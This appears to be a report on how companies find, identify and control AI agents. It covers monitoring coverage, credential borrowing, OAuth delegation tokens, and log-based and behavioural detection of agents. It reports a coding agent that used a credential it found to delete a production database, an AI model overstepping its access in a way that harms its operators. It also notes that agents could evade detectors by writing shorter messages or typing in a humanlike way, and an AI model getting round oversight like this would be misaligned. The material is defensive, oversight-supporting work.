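*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that developers regularly report the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. This monitoring takes place after agents have acted. An AI model reads transcripts of their work and flags anything suspicious for people to review. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published any information about this kind of monitoring.

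This measure largely avoids the problem of the unknown total. A developer runs its own models, so it can count the outputs they produce without knowing how many agents requested them. The count could still miss outputs from another company's model, or from a copy of a model that someone runs outside the developer's normal systems.

The breakdown by type matters for the same reason as risk tiers in a register. Suppose a developer's models produce 900 million outputs in its coding tools, all of which it monitors, and 100 million in automated research, half of which it monitors. The overall figure is 95%, even though half of the research outputs are unmonitored. A high fraction also doesn't show that the monitoring works, so GovAI wants developers to plant transcripts of simulated attacks, report how many reach a human reviewer, and state how long detection takes.

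An ordinary company can calculate something similar if it buys access to language models through a central account. It can take a month's requests and work out what share came from registered agents. This share gives busy agents more weight than idle ones, so it should supplement coverage by number of agents. It also leaves out every agent that an employee pays for privately.

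## How agents come to act under someone else's credentials

A company can work out what share of its model requests came from registered agents only if each request shows which agent sent it. Many don't, because the agent used credentials belonging to a person or another program. Agents borrow credentials in five common ways: through a user's open session, a consent screen, their builder's login, a shared account, or a copied key.

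### Sessions and consent screens

The simplest way is to work inside a session that the user has already opened, as the developer's coding agent did with the code repository. The agent can then do anything there that she can. The repository's log shows her name, and probably her usual laptop and network address. When she leaves the company and somebody disables her account, the agent also loses access, provided the repository ends open sessions too.

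Agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing are an extreme case. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that these agents bypass the controls that companies put on programs' access to their systems. A website receives the same clicks from the agent as from the user, so it can almost never tell them apart.

Other agents get access through a consent screen, where a user agrees to let an application read her files, for example. The service then issues a token in her name under OAuth, the usual standard for granting such access. The token limits the agent to certain kinds of action, called scopes, but a scope can be very broad. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity*, a post by the founder of a company that sells login software, uses Google Drive as an example. An employee can give an agent individual files she picks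 or let it read every file she can reach, including folders that a colleague shared with her years ago, but Google offers no scope that covers only selected folders.

The log shows that the employee opened the file. It may also include an identifier for the application, but this shows only the type of agent, according to CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments*. If a thousand employees use the same coding product, all their agents can have the same identifier.

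When the employee leaves, disabling her account normally stops the agent if the service relies on the company's login system. If she connected an outside service that has its own accounts, somebody has to remove the access she granted there. Hyperagent, a platform for running agents, had to ask its users to do this after a security incident at Composio, which connected its agents to other services. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* directs users to remove the connection in each service's settings. Users who had supplied a key instead had to revoke it at the service and create a new one, because neither Hyperagent nor Composio could invalidate it. A company removing a former employee's connections would first have to find out which services she had connected.

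### Agents that run on their builder's access

Low-code platforms let staff assemble agents from ready-made parts. A builder can connect an agent to a database with her own login and then share the agent with colleagues, who all reach the database under her login. In its instructions for Copilot Studio, Microsoft recommends this setting for low-risk tasks, such as looking up a weather forecast or the support team's phone number. It tells builders to make each user sign in when only certain people should see the data. But Microsoft (2026) warns that builders often choose their own login for convenience while testing, and that the agent keeps their permissions after they publish it.

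When an agent uses its builder's credentials, the database logs the builder's name for every query, whoever asked the question. In the healthcare case that a practitioner described to Elsayed and Jones, an agent set up this way would lead investigators to the employee who built it, although her colleague had read the patient records.

An agent whose builder has left may keep running with nobody responsible for it. It may also stop working. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that automated workflows can fail if they use connections tied to the departed person's account. An agent can also run normally until its login needs renewing and then fail. The company may only learn that the agent existed when a process that depends on it breaks.

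Microsoft lets builders use their own credentials in this way by default, but administrators can ban it. The ban applies immediately to every existing agent in the chosen part of the company's system. Users then have to sign in themselves, and scheduled agents fail because nobody is there to sign in. The company therefore has to give those agents another identity before it imposes the ban.

### Shared accounts and copied keys

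An agent that uses a shared service account can do everything the account allows, which may be far more than its task requires. The log records only the account, not which agent used it. When an employee leaves, the account and the agent both keep working. If she took a copy of the account's key, she can also keep using the account from outside, unless the company changes the key or restricts where it works.

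People also paste keys into scripts or an agent's settings. Some of these keys belong to service accounts, and others are personal access tokens, which users create so that programs can act in their name. Zitadel's founder says that pasting a personal token into an agent's environment is the most common arrangement in practice, but he gives no figures. The log shows the user's name, as it does with an open session, but the token keeps working after the user logs out.

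When an employee leaves, disabling her account usually stops her personal tokens from working, but not a service account's key. Anyone who can read an agent's definition can read a key written into it. Microsoft notes that such keys are not covered by the controls companies apply to properly stored ones, such as regular replacement.

An agent may also find a credential that nobody meant to give it. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) briefly describes an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent found a long-lived credential and used it to delete a production database within seconds. The credential gave the agent far more access than its task required.

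METR (2026) published a detailed account in August of how it lost a key. In March, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher wanted to reach the agents' dashboard over the internet, so they put it behind a Google login. The dashboard's code, largely written by an AI, contained a fault that silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to anyone for several days.

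METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI. The attacker then asked one of the agents for the key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations regularly use large amounts of model output, and its staff were used to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Not all users of its internal dashboard could see the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits. Since METR was not paying for the credits, no budget ran out, and it had no way to set a spending limit on that key.

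The key identified METR's account, not the researcher's agents, so METR could not distinguish the theft from legitimate work by the key alone. METR traced the usage to the server only after recognising that the increase did not come from an evaluation. Although a separate key for these agents would not have prevented the theft, it would probably have made the theft easier to notice, because a small project would suddenly have been using hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of credits. METR could also have cancelled that key without affecting other work.

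METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information. It has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

### Impersonation and delegation

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program can exchange one token for another at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user.

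In impersonation, the program receives some or all of the user's rights, and the system it contacts cannot tell it apart from the user. The server can still limit what the program may do and for how long. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the program is acting on the user's behalf.

Suppose the company stops the coding agent from using the developer's session and has it request a token for the repository instead. To read one file, the agent would go through these steps:

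1. It sends the authorization server a token that represents the developer, called the subject token.
2. For delegation, it also sends a token that represents the agent, called the actor token. The standard makes this optional, but without it the server can only issue a token for impersonation.
3. The server checks the request against the company's policy and issues a new token for the repository.
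4. The agent sends that token to the repository, which checks that it is valid and allows reading, and returns the file.
5. The repository adds a line to its log.

Leaving out the issuer and expiry time, a token for impersonation could look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

The "aud" field contains the system that should accept the token, "sub" contains the subject (the person whose access it grants), and "scope" lists the permitted actions. A token for delegation has one more field, "act", which identifies the agent:

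```json
{
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

What reaches the log also depends on the repository:

| Token | Line in the repository's log |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | 10:42, developer@example.com, read totals.sql |
| Delegation, and the repository records "act" | 10:42, developer@example.com via coding-agent, read totals.sql |
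| Delegation, but the repository ignores "act" | 10:42, developer@example.com, read totals.sql |

The last line is identical to the one for impersonation. The standard specifies how a system should use the "act" field when deciding whether to allow access, but it does not require the system to log it. A repository built before agents were common may accept the token, check the developer's permissions, and log her name as it always has.

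An investigator may still be able to identify the agent from the authorization server's log, which can show who requested each token. But this works reliably only if the repository logs the token's identifier, so that the investigator can match the two logs. Otherwise the investigator has to compare times, which may not distinguish the agent's activity from the developer's if she was also reading files that morning.

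Login software alone cannot fill this gap, because it does not detect which files an agent opens in another company's system. Zitadel admits a similar weakness in its own product, which can issue tokens with an "act" field. The product's audit log records that it issued the token and that an impersonation took place, but not what the agent then did. This admission is more persuasive than Zitadel's claims about the product it is planning, because a vendor has little reason to invent a shortcoming.

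Agents that start other agents complicate the record further. If the coding agent gives its task to a helper, the token can show the helper in the "act" field, with the coding agent nested inside the helper's entry. Systems must base access decisions only on the current agent and the token's main fields, and treat earlier agents as background information. A log that keeps only the current agent would name the helper, which may have existed for only two minutes, and omit the coding agent that started it.

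Exchanging a token also affects how quickly a company can stop an agent. Jones and colleagues note in the token exchange standard that the exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one. If an administrator cancels the developer's original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel both. The example tokens in the standard last between one minute and one hour. With a one-hour token, an agent making a hundred requests a minute could send up to 6,000 more.

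### Okta's test with a salary ledger

In June 2026, Okta tested whether an agent could get more access than the person using it. It set up a finance server with three permissions, which let a user read their own pay, read everyone's pay, or change anyone's pay. Charlie, an engineer, could read only his own. Alice, who plans compensation, could read everyone's. Bob, who works in the chief financial officer's office, could do all three.

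Each of them asked an agent for increasing amounts of access. In one version of the test, Okta registered the agent as an ordinary service application, the type of identity companies give to programs with fixed jobs, and the agent exchanged tokens to act for the user. In the other, the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App Access, a method that Okta helped write.

| Access requested | Is the user entitled to it? | Agent as service application | Agent with its own identity |
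|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie: read his own pay | Yes | Granted | Granted |
| Charlie: read everyone's pay | No | Granted | Refused |
| Charlie: read everyone's pay and change it | No | Granted | Refused |
| Alice: read everyone's pay | Yes | Granted | Granted |
| Alice: read everyone's pay and change it | No | Granted | Refused |

In both versions, Bob's agent received everything he asked for, as it should have. The service application gave Charlie's agent access to the whole ledger, including the chief executive's salary.

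The published Okta token that opened the ledger had Charlie as its subject and included an application identifier, but it had no "act" field. If the finance server logged only the subject, its log would misleadingly show that Charlie had read the salaries of everyone at the company.

Okta tested one agent on one server and sells the version that performed better. When the agent was given its own identity, the authorization server also began to check what the user was entitled to. This check led to the refusals, but Okta presents the identity as the only change. RFC 8693 leaves such checks to whoever runs the server, so a company could in principle apply them to a service application too. An agent with its own identity and no such check could still open the ledger for Charlie, although the log might then show correctly which agent had done it. The test is good evidence that a common shortcut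 can give an agent far too much access, but it does not show that a separate identity is enough to prevent this.

### Separate identities and what they cost

If every agent had its own identity, systems could log the agent by name, and the company could limit its access to what its task requires. The company could also suspend the coding agent without locking the developer out or stopping the nightly report. When an agent's owner left, the agent could keep running under a new owner without the old owner's account. For these reasons, South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. Many other advocates, including Okta, Zitadel and CrowdStrike, sell identity software, so they have less reason to emphasize the drawbacks.

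The most obvious burden of giving agents their own accounts is the number of accounts to manage. If a company has 1,000 agents and each uses five systems, somebody has to grant, review and eventually remove 5,000 sets of permissions. South suggests managing agents with SCIM, a standard companies already use to create and delete employees' accounts across many systems, and describes an experimental extension of it for agents.

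If a company retires an agent and cancels its credentials but leaves its identity in place, other systems may still trust that identity, and an attacker could exploit it later. Teams may also give several agents one identity to save work, and then the log doesn't show which agent acted.

Older systems may recognise only users or simple keys. South proposes a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the old system. It checks the agent's token, records both the user and the agent, and contacts the old system with a key it accepts. The old system's log will show only the gateway's account, so investigators also have to check the gateway's log. The gateway holds keys to many systems, which makes it an attractive target.

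In the Google Drive example, a company could give the agent its own Google account and share only three folders with it. Google would enforce the limit, but it would not record which employee had asked the agent to open a file. A gateway could record this and check every request against the folders the employee had approved. Zitadel recommends using both the separate account and the gateway, so that a fault in the gateway exposes at most those three folders.

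Separate identities can also make access worse, as an uncapped agent in Okta's test would. The safe rule when an agent works for one person is

effective access = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ what the system offers

where ∩ means that something must be in all of the sets. Charlie's agent could have permission to read every salary, but it would show him only his own.

The rule is harder to apply when no single user is present. A scheduled agent has no user whose permissions could limit it, so its own permissions have to be narrow. CrowdStrike gives the example of an agent that handles personnel cases and has general access to salary data. While working on one employee's case, it should see only that employee's salary, even if that employee did not start the agent. An agent in a group chat may serve ten people with different permissions, and South knows of no widely used protocol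 that supports this. The company could limit the agent to information that all ten may see, but it might then be unable to do its job.

An agent that has its own identity can still borrow someone else's access. To prevent this, the company would have to run the coding agent where it cannot reach the developer's open session or the key in the configuration file, for example in an isolated environment on her laptop.

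### Standards and how far companies use them

Token exchange has been a standard for more than six years, but engineers are still working out how to apply it to agents. A token's "act" field can identify an agent and could contain the identifier of one running copy, but it does not show whether the user started the agent or is merely the subject of the case the agent is handling. CrowdStrike therefore slightly overstates the gap when it argues that OAuth tokens have no standard fields for a particular running agent, the user it works for, and the relationship between them.

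Two recent proposals address parts of the problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the acting agent in several types of token, which existing standards do not provide. RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier agents in a chain but does not define common rules for adding to that list, checking it, or deciding who may see it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six sets of rules for this, which differ in how much of the chain they reveal.

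Both are drafts from April and June 2026 that expire before the end of the year unless renewed. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, so publication does not mean the organisation has endorsed it.

Work on related problems is further along. According to Zitadel, the OpenID Foundation finished a standard in January 2026 that lets a system ask a central service whether to allow each request. The standard could enforce limits too detailed for a token's scope, but few companies use it so far. For browser agents, a proposal called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can recognise the agent's platform. South notes that the signature establishes trust in the platform but does not grant the agent any particular permission to act on a user's behalf.

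There is little evidence on how widely token exchange is used for agents. Zitadel's founder says that almost nobody uses it, even where the software supports it, but gives no number. He says this is because handing an agent a session takes one line of configuration, while setting up a narrower token takes an afternoon and requires somebody to write down what the agent may do. Registration faces the same obstacle.

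A company can improve its own systems without waiting for new standards. South finds that existing OAuth methods work well when a user is present and one organisation controls everything involved. The company in the example could start by having the sales database accept the report's key only from the servers that run the report and the other programs that share the key. The coding agent on the developer's laptop would then need its own token to query the database, and the company could configure the database to log the token's "act" field.

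## Finding these agents in sign-in and activity logs

Until a company's systems log the agent as well as the user, the company has to infer from its existing records which activity came from agents. Login systems, file stores and code repositories keep these records themselves, so the records can reveal an agent running on a machine the company cannot search. Some records nearly prove that an agent was involved, while others only suggest it.

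### Grants, tokens, keys and timing

The best place to start is the list of applications to which users have granted access. When an employee approves an agent on a consent screen, the login system stores the application's name, the employee, the scopes and the date. An administrator can usually export the whole list at once. An entry appears as soon as the employee consents, so the list includes agents that have not yet done anything. But it does not show which applications are agents. An application called "Meeting helper" could be an agent or a plain calendar tool, so somebody has to look it up.

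The application identifier attached to a token links a grant to activity. If the file store logs the identifier, an investigator can separate the files an employee opened in her browser from those an application opened in her name. Copies of a product can share an identifier, so the investigator also needs to know the user to identify a single agent, and even then can do so only if that user runs one copy. An agent that works through a general command-line tool may appear under that tool's identifier instead.

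Many platforms log when somebody creates a key, and a new key that makes thousands of requests in its first hour almost certainly belongs to a program. Some platforms also log the address each request came from. In the sales-report example, the database could have recorded the report's service account connecting from a developer's laptop for the first time. That would be strong evidence that someone or something had borrowed the key, but it wouldn't show that an agent had done so, because the developer could have pasted the key into a query tool herself.

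Web requests usually include a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser or program, but a program can send a false one. In *FP-Agent*, a study of agents that operate web browsers, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note that many of these agents run in an ordinary Chromium-based browser and therefore send a generic string. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, its network address doesn't help identify it either. Canale and Soulis similarly note that network logs show an encrypted connection to a model provider but not the program that opened it.

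The timing and order of actions are the weakest evidence. An agent may open files faster than anyone could read them, or work through the night, but many ordinary programs do the same. Sometimes there is no better evidence, as with the developer's coding agent, which worked in her own session and left no separate grant, identifier or key in the repository's log.

### Matching grants and keys to the register

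A company can combine these sources in five steps:

1. Collect every grant, personal token and service-account key, with its holder, scopes, creation date and last use. The secret part of a key is unnecessary if the platform gives each key a separate identifier.
2. Remove those that match a record in the register, along with applications that somebody has already checked and found not to be agents. The match has to include the user. Otherwise, one employee's registered agent would hide a colleague's unregistered copy of the same product.
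3. Link each remaining grant or key to its activity over the past month, including what it read or changed, when, and from which address.
4. Test whether a person was present, by comparing the times of the activity with recent logins and with the times when the account holder's devices were unlocked.
5. Ask the account holder what the activity was. Then either register the agent or note the innocent explanation, so that nobody asks again next month.

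The second step works only if inventory records list the credentials that each agent uses. Otherwise, log searches will keep flagging registered agents as possibly unregistered, and their owners may reasonably question the point of registering them.

The fourth step can show that a program acted alone, but it cannot show that a person acted, because an agent can run while its user is working. The developer was at her laptop while her agent read the forty files. A company that investigated only night-time activity would miss most of the agents that staff use as assistants during the working day. The step also uses data about when employees are at their desks, which some will resent, so it makes sense to apply it only to the grants and keys that remain after the second step.

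### An account that reads 900 files at night

Suppose a file store's log shows that a purchasing analyst's account read 900 files between 1:10 and 1:55 in the morning, or one every three seconds. Her laptop had been locked since the previous evening, and no other device had an active session. She evidently did not open the files herself, but several kinds of program could have, including some that can run on a locked laptop.

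| Explanation | What the logs would probably show |
|---|---|
| Backup | Every file in folder order, at the same hour each night, often from a server |
| Sync client | Files that changed recently, or a whole folder once after somebody set up a new device |
| Scheduled script | The same folder on a fixed timetable, with evenly spaced requests |
| Agent | Searches followed by reads, uneven pauses, some files opened twice |
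| Intruder | An unfamiliar address, wide access and no similar activity before |

These patterns overlap. An agent told to summarise everything in a folder would open the files in order, much like a backup. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. Rules based only on behaviour cannot distinguish the two. A script that sends each file to a language model in a fixed order is not an agent, but the file store would record the same reads.

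The investigator can learn more about the analyst's case from evidence other than timing. The reads carry the application identifier of a document tool that is not in the register. The list of grants shows that the analyst approved this tool twelve days earlier and let it read every file she can open. Before each batch of reads, the tool searched for words such as "renewal" and "notice period", and most of the 900 files are supplier contracts. It also ran on two earlier nights and opened different folders each time.

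An agent is now the most likely explanation, but an attacker could still be responsible, because attackers sometimes trick employees into approving malicious applications. The security team therefore suspends the tool's access first. They then phone the analyst rather than email her, since someone who controlled her account could answer an email. They start by asking whether she knows what the tool was doing that night, because asking whether she has been using an unapproved agent might prompt her to say no.

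She says she had the agent compare notice periods before a round of contract renewals. The company registers the agent and restores its access, but only to the contracts folder. If she had said it was a simple script, the investigator would have had to read the script, because no log would have shown whether she was right.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Software that could flag agents by their behaviour alone would save a lot of work. But agents may account for only a small share of all activity, so even a test that rarely mistakes people for agents will produce many false alarms.

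Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions in a month and 1% of them, or 1,000, are agents. A test catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions:

- correct alerts: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- false alerts: 2% of 99,000 = 1,980
- total: 2,880

Only 31% of the alerts correctly identify a session with an agent. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the company spends 720 hours a month checking them, including 495 hours on sessions without an agent. The percentage of correct alerts would change considerably if agents accounted for a larger or smaller share of sessions.

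| Sessions that are agents | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |

A vendor that advertises a test as "90% accurate" leaves out the figure buyers most need, which is how often the test flags sessions that don't involve an agent. If agents account for 1% of sessions, the test must flag fewer than 1% of the other sessions for at least half its alerts to be right.

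Narrowing the search first helps more than modestly improving the test. Suppose the company tests only the 5,000 sessions that used a grant or key with no matching record, and 800 of those are agents. The test then raises 720 correct alerts and 84 false ones, so about 90% of the alerts are correct. But the company now misses 280 of the 1,000 agents instead of 100. The test misses 80 of the 800, and the other 200 are never tested because they used an open session or some other route that left no grant or key to match.

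### What coding agents leave in repositories

Code repositories provide the best measurements of how well this kind of detection works. Coding agents often commit (save a set of changes to a repository) under a developer's account, but many also add a signature. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as a co-author. Researchers can use the signed commits as known examples, hide the signatures, and test whether software still recognises the agent.

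The signatures alone have supported several estimates of how common coding agents are. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, examined 128,018 public projects on GitHub, the largest host of public code, on 21 February 2026. Each had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the three months before they drew the sample. They searched for traces of 63 agents using rules of four kinds:

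- files that configure or instruct an agent, such as one named CLAUDE.md
- known agents named as the author or co-author of a commit
- branches (separate lines of work) with names that an agent creates, such as those beginning "copilot/"
- labels on pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) that name an agent

Manual checks of about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests found clear mistakes in at most 2% of each group, along with some borderline cases.

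They counted 15,467 projects as having agent files, including some that mentioned the files only in a list of things to keep out of the repository. Another 12,951 projects had no such files but had commits or pull requests with an agent's marks. The total was 28,418 projects, or 22.2%.

The upper figure of 28.7% allows for projects that left no trace. Of the 15,467 projects with files, 9,440 also had marked commits or pull requests, which is 61%. Robbes and colleagues assumed that marks would reveal the same share of the agent users who had no files. The 12,951 would then be 61% of about 21,220, which brings the total to about 36,690. This is equivalent to the two-list formula for estimating a register's coverage:

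15,467 × 22,391 / 9,440 ≈ 36,690 projects

where 22,391 is the number of projects with marked commits or pull requests, with or without files.

As with a register, the total is too low if the same projects tend to be missing from both lists, and there is some sign of that here. In the counts that Robbes and colleagues publish, 65% of projects with visible agent files also had marked commits, compared with only 44% of projects that kept the files out of the repository. Developers who hide one trace seem more likely to hide the other. By a rough calculation, if 44% were the right share for projects without visible files, the total would be about 35%, so the true figure could be higher than 28.7%.

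Signatures give only a lower bound on agent use, because unsigned commits may also come from agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not sign its commits. Users of other agents can switch signatures off, and Robbes and colleagues saw developers go to some trouble to remove them. Some developers also check the agent's work and then commit it themselves, which leaves no signature even though they aren't trying to hide the agent's involvement. The detection rules will also have missed some agents altogether.

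The estimates can also overstate current use, because a project may keep a configuration file from an abandoned experiment. They count projects rather than the amount of work agents do, so a project with one signed commit among thousands counts as much as one in which an agent writes nearly everything.

The share has risen quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated it at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. In early April 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues applied their rules to the older projects again and found 26% to 33%, as reported in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). Among nearly 12,800 projects created since late August 2025, the range was 72% to 76%. Many of these newer projects are tools for AI agents, so that range is probably a poor guide to, for example, an insurance company's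 code. The researchers suspect that companies use coding agents more than open-source projects do, because employers pay for them, but they have no data from private repositories.

### Recognising agents by what they write

If a developer removes the signature, software can still analyse how the agent describes its work. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, and it identified which agent had written a pull request with an F1 score of 97%. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of true items found.) Every pull request in the test came from an agent, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier can tell agents from people, which discovery requires. The classifier also found only 57% of the pull requests written by Claude Code, which had by far the fewest examples.

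*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a later study, added 6,618 pull requests supposedly written by humans. With signatures, agents' names and links to their websites removed, the software distinguished agents' pull requests from human ones with an F1 score of 0.89. The score fell to 0.81 when the software used only the title and description and was tested on projects that were not in its training data. The software identified agents mainly by how they explained their changes, and the code itself contributed little.

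Ghaleb also found that 334 of the "human" pull requests, or 5%, contained explicit signs of an agent, such as a line crediting one. Anyone who sorts work into human and AI by account name will also mislabel some agent work as human. The software had no access to these signs, yet they appeared in 39% of the "human" pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to come from an agent. There was therefore some basis for its ratings, even where they contradicted the label.

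The F1 score of 0.89 comes from a test in which half the pull requests were by agents. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detection with a more realistic share of agent work in *Agent or Human?*. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established public projects, removed the signatures, and tested several detectors on 2.7 million recent commits from projects that the detectors had not seen in training. Signed agent commits made up 5.9% of the commits tested.

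Their best detector, which used the words in the message and in the changed code, scored a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one 86% of the time. At the threshold they had set beforehand, it found half the agent commits, but only 33% of the commits it flagged were by agents. By those figures, about 160,000 of its 240,000 flags were wrong, even though it flagged only about 6% of human commits. This is a measured case of the base-rate problem, in which most flags are wrong because human commits far outnumber agent ones. Ghaleb's detector would probably have the same problem. If agents wrote 5.9% of the work, a detector that classified 89% of both groups correctly would also be right in only about a third of its flags.

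Some of the 160,000 may not be mistakes, because a commit counted as "human" if it had no known signature. Horikawa and colleagues say they do not know in which direction this affects their results. They also warn that commits with a hidden signature may differ from commits by someone who never wanted a signature.

Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. Telling an agent to write short messages might therefore defeat much of the detection. The table shows how a second detector, which used 32 measurements such as message length, performed in harder tests. Each score is the chance that the detector ranks an agent commit above a human one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The tests used different sets of commits, so their scores are only roughly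 comparable.

| Harder test | Agent | Usual score | Score in harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only commits of similar size | Claude Code | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Leave the agent out of the training data | Claude Code | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Leave the agent out of the training data | Copilot | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Test in May 2026 instead of July 2025 | Copilot | 0.83 | 0.61 |

The last row is a problem for anyone tracking agents over time. Copilot's score recovered to 0.78 by August 2026 without any change to the detector. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that fewer commits carried Copilot's usual template during the dip. A company counting flagged commits each month might have concluded that its developers had stopped using Copilot.

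Asking the developer does not always settle the question either. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contributor who submitted a change to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed his comment. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines of code as they typed. The commits had no signature, so nobody could show who was right.

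Horikawa and colleagues recommend using scores of this kind to decide which commits to review first, and requiring developers to declare their use of agents if a project needs to know who wrote what. An automatic check can reject any commit that lacks a declaration, but it cannot verify that a declaration is true. A company can compare the declaration with the developer's grants, keys and model usage, which researchers studying public code cannot see.

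### Recognising agents by how they type and scroll

Agents that operate a browser leave a different kind of trace. Wang and colleagues built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. A script on each page recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements, which ordinary server logs do not contain.

The agents did not imitate human behaviour. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some pasted text or filled in a field without pressing any keys, and those that typed averaged less than a hundredth of a second between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut.

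A classifier based on this behaviour told the seven agents and the students apart with an F1 score of 0.999. A classifier using only browser and device details scored 0.82, partly because three of the agents produced identical details when they ran on the same computer. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser and device details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

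These scores also come from an unusual mix of visitors. Agents made 7,000 of the recorded visits and students only 546, whereas a company's website normally gets far more visits from people than from agents. The combined classifier made no mistakes in the main test, but that test used only a fifth of the data, including about 109 human visits. Making no mistakes on so few visits is consistent with wrongly flagging up to about 3% of people. That is more than the 2% that produced 1,980 false alerts in the invented example.

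Even so, behaviour revealed agents that a widely used defence missed. Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking controls in the free service of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, but the controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. The researchers think Manus was blocked because it identifies itself.

A company could use this method on web applications that it runs itself, where it can add the recording script. The script would record how staff type and move the mouse, and would still miss agents that call a service directly without opening a page. The method may also stop working if developers make their agents behave more like people. Wang and colleagues expect such an arms race, and an agent that moved the pointer gradually and typed more slowly would lack two of the clearest signs.

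## Finding agents on the machines where they run

The database in the sales-report example could log which account connected, when, and perhaps from which address, but not which program on the laptop opened the connection. The laptop's operating system has that information. Windows keeps a list of running programs, called processes, with the account each one runs under, the process that started it, and the addresses it is connected to. Someone who examined the laptop during the queries could have seen that a command started by the coding agent was connected to the database, and that the developer had no query tool open.

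The computer also holds evidence that the company's network equipment cannot collect. A laptop at home may never send its traffic through the office network, and an agent that uses a model stored on the laptop sends nothing to a provider.

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for agents on Windows laptops, desktops and servers. They know of no earlier academic work that compares methods of detecting agents on the same set of tests, so there is little to check their results against.

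### What an agent leaves behind

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on a computer into six layers:

- **Identity:** the program's file name, its location and its publisher's digital signature
- **Runtime:** the command that started the process, and the processes it has started in turn
- **Network:** the services it is connected to
- **Installation:** records of installed programs, editor extensions and code packages
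- **Configuration:** settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and settings that say which model service to use
- **History:** traces that Windows keeps of recently run programs, and the dates on an agent's own history folders

Runtime and network evidence shows what is happening now. The other layers mostly show what somebody installed or used earlier, so they can reveal an agent that is not running during the search. The amount of this evidence depends on the type of software, and Canale and Soulis distinguish nine types.

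| Class | Examples | Layers with the strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except runtime |
| Agents and assistants inside other editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
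| Browsers with built-in agents, AI browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Supporting programs | MCP servers, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration |

These classes overlap, so adding them up would overcount agents. For example, Claude Code can run inside an editor and start several MCP servers, so a search could report one agent under three classes. A program that only runs a model locally is not an agent, although it suggests that one may be nearby.

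Home-made agents are hard to find. On the laptop used for the tests, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including an editor extension in two versions and a dated project history. A short Python script that did the same kind of work left only a shell (a program that carries out typed commands) and a connection to a model provider. The script ran under the file name of Python itself, as thousands of harmless scripts do. Once it stopped, nothing on the computer showed that an agent had run.

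Configuration files can help find agents that are idle. According to Canale and Soulis, the security company Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developers' environments and found at least one MCP server installed for 50.8% of the developers. The figure counts tools for agents rather than agents, and it comes from a company that sells scanning software, but it suggests that configuration is a productive place to search on developers' machines.

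### The behavioural twin

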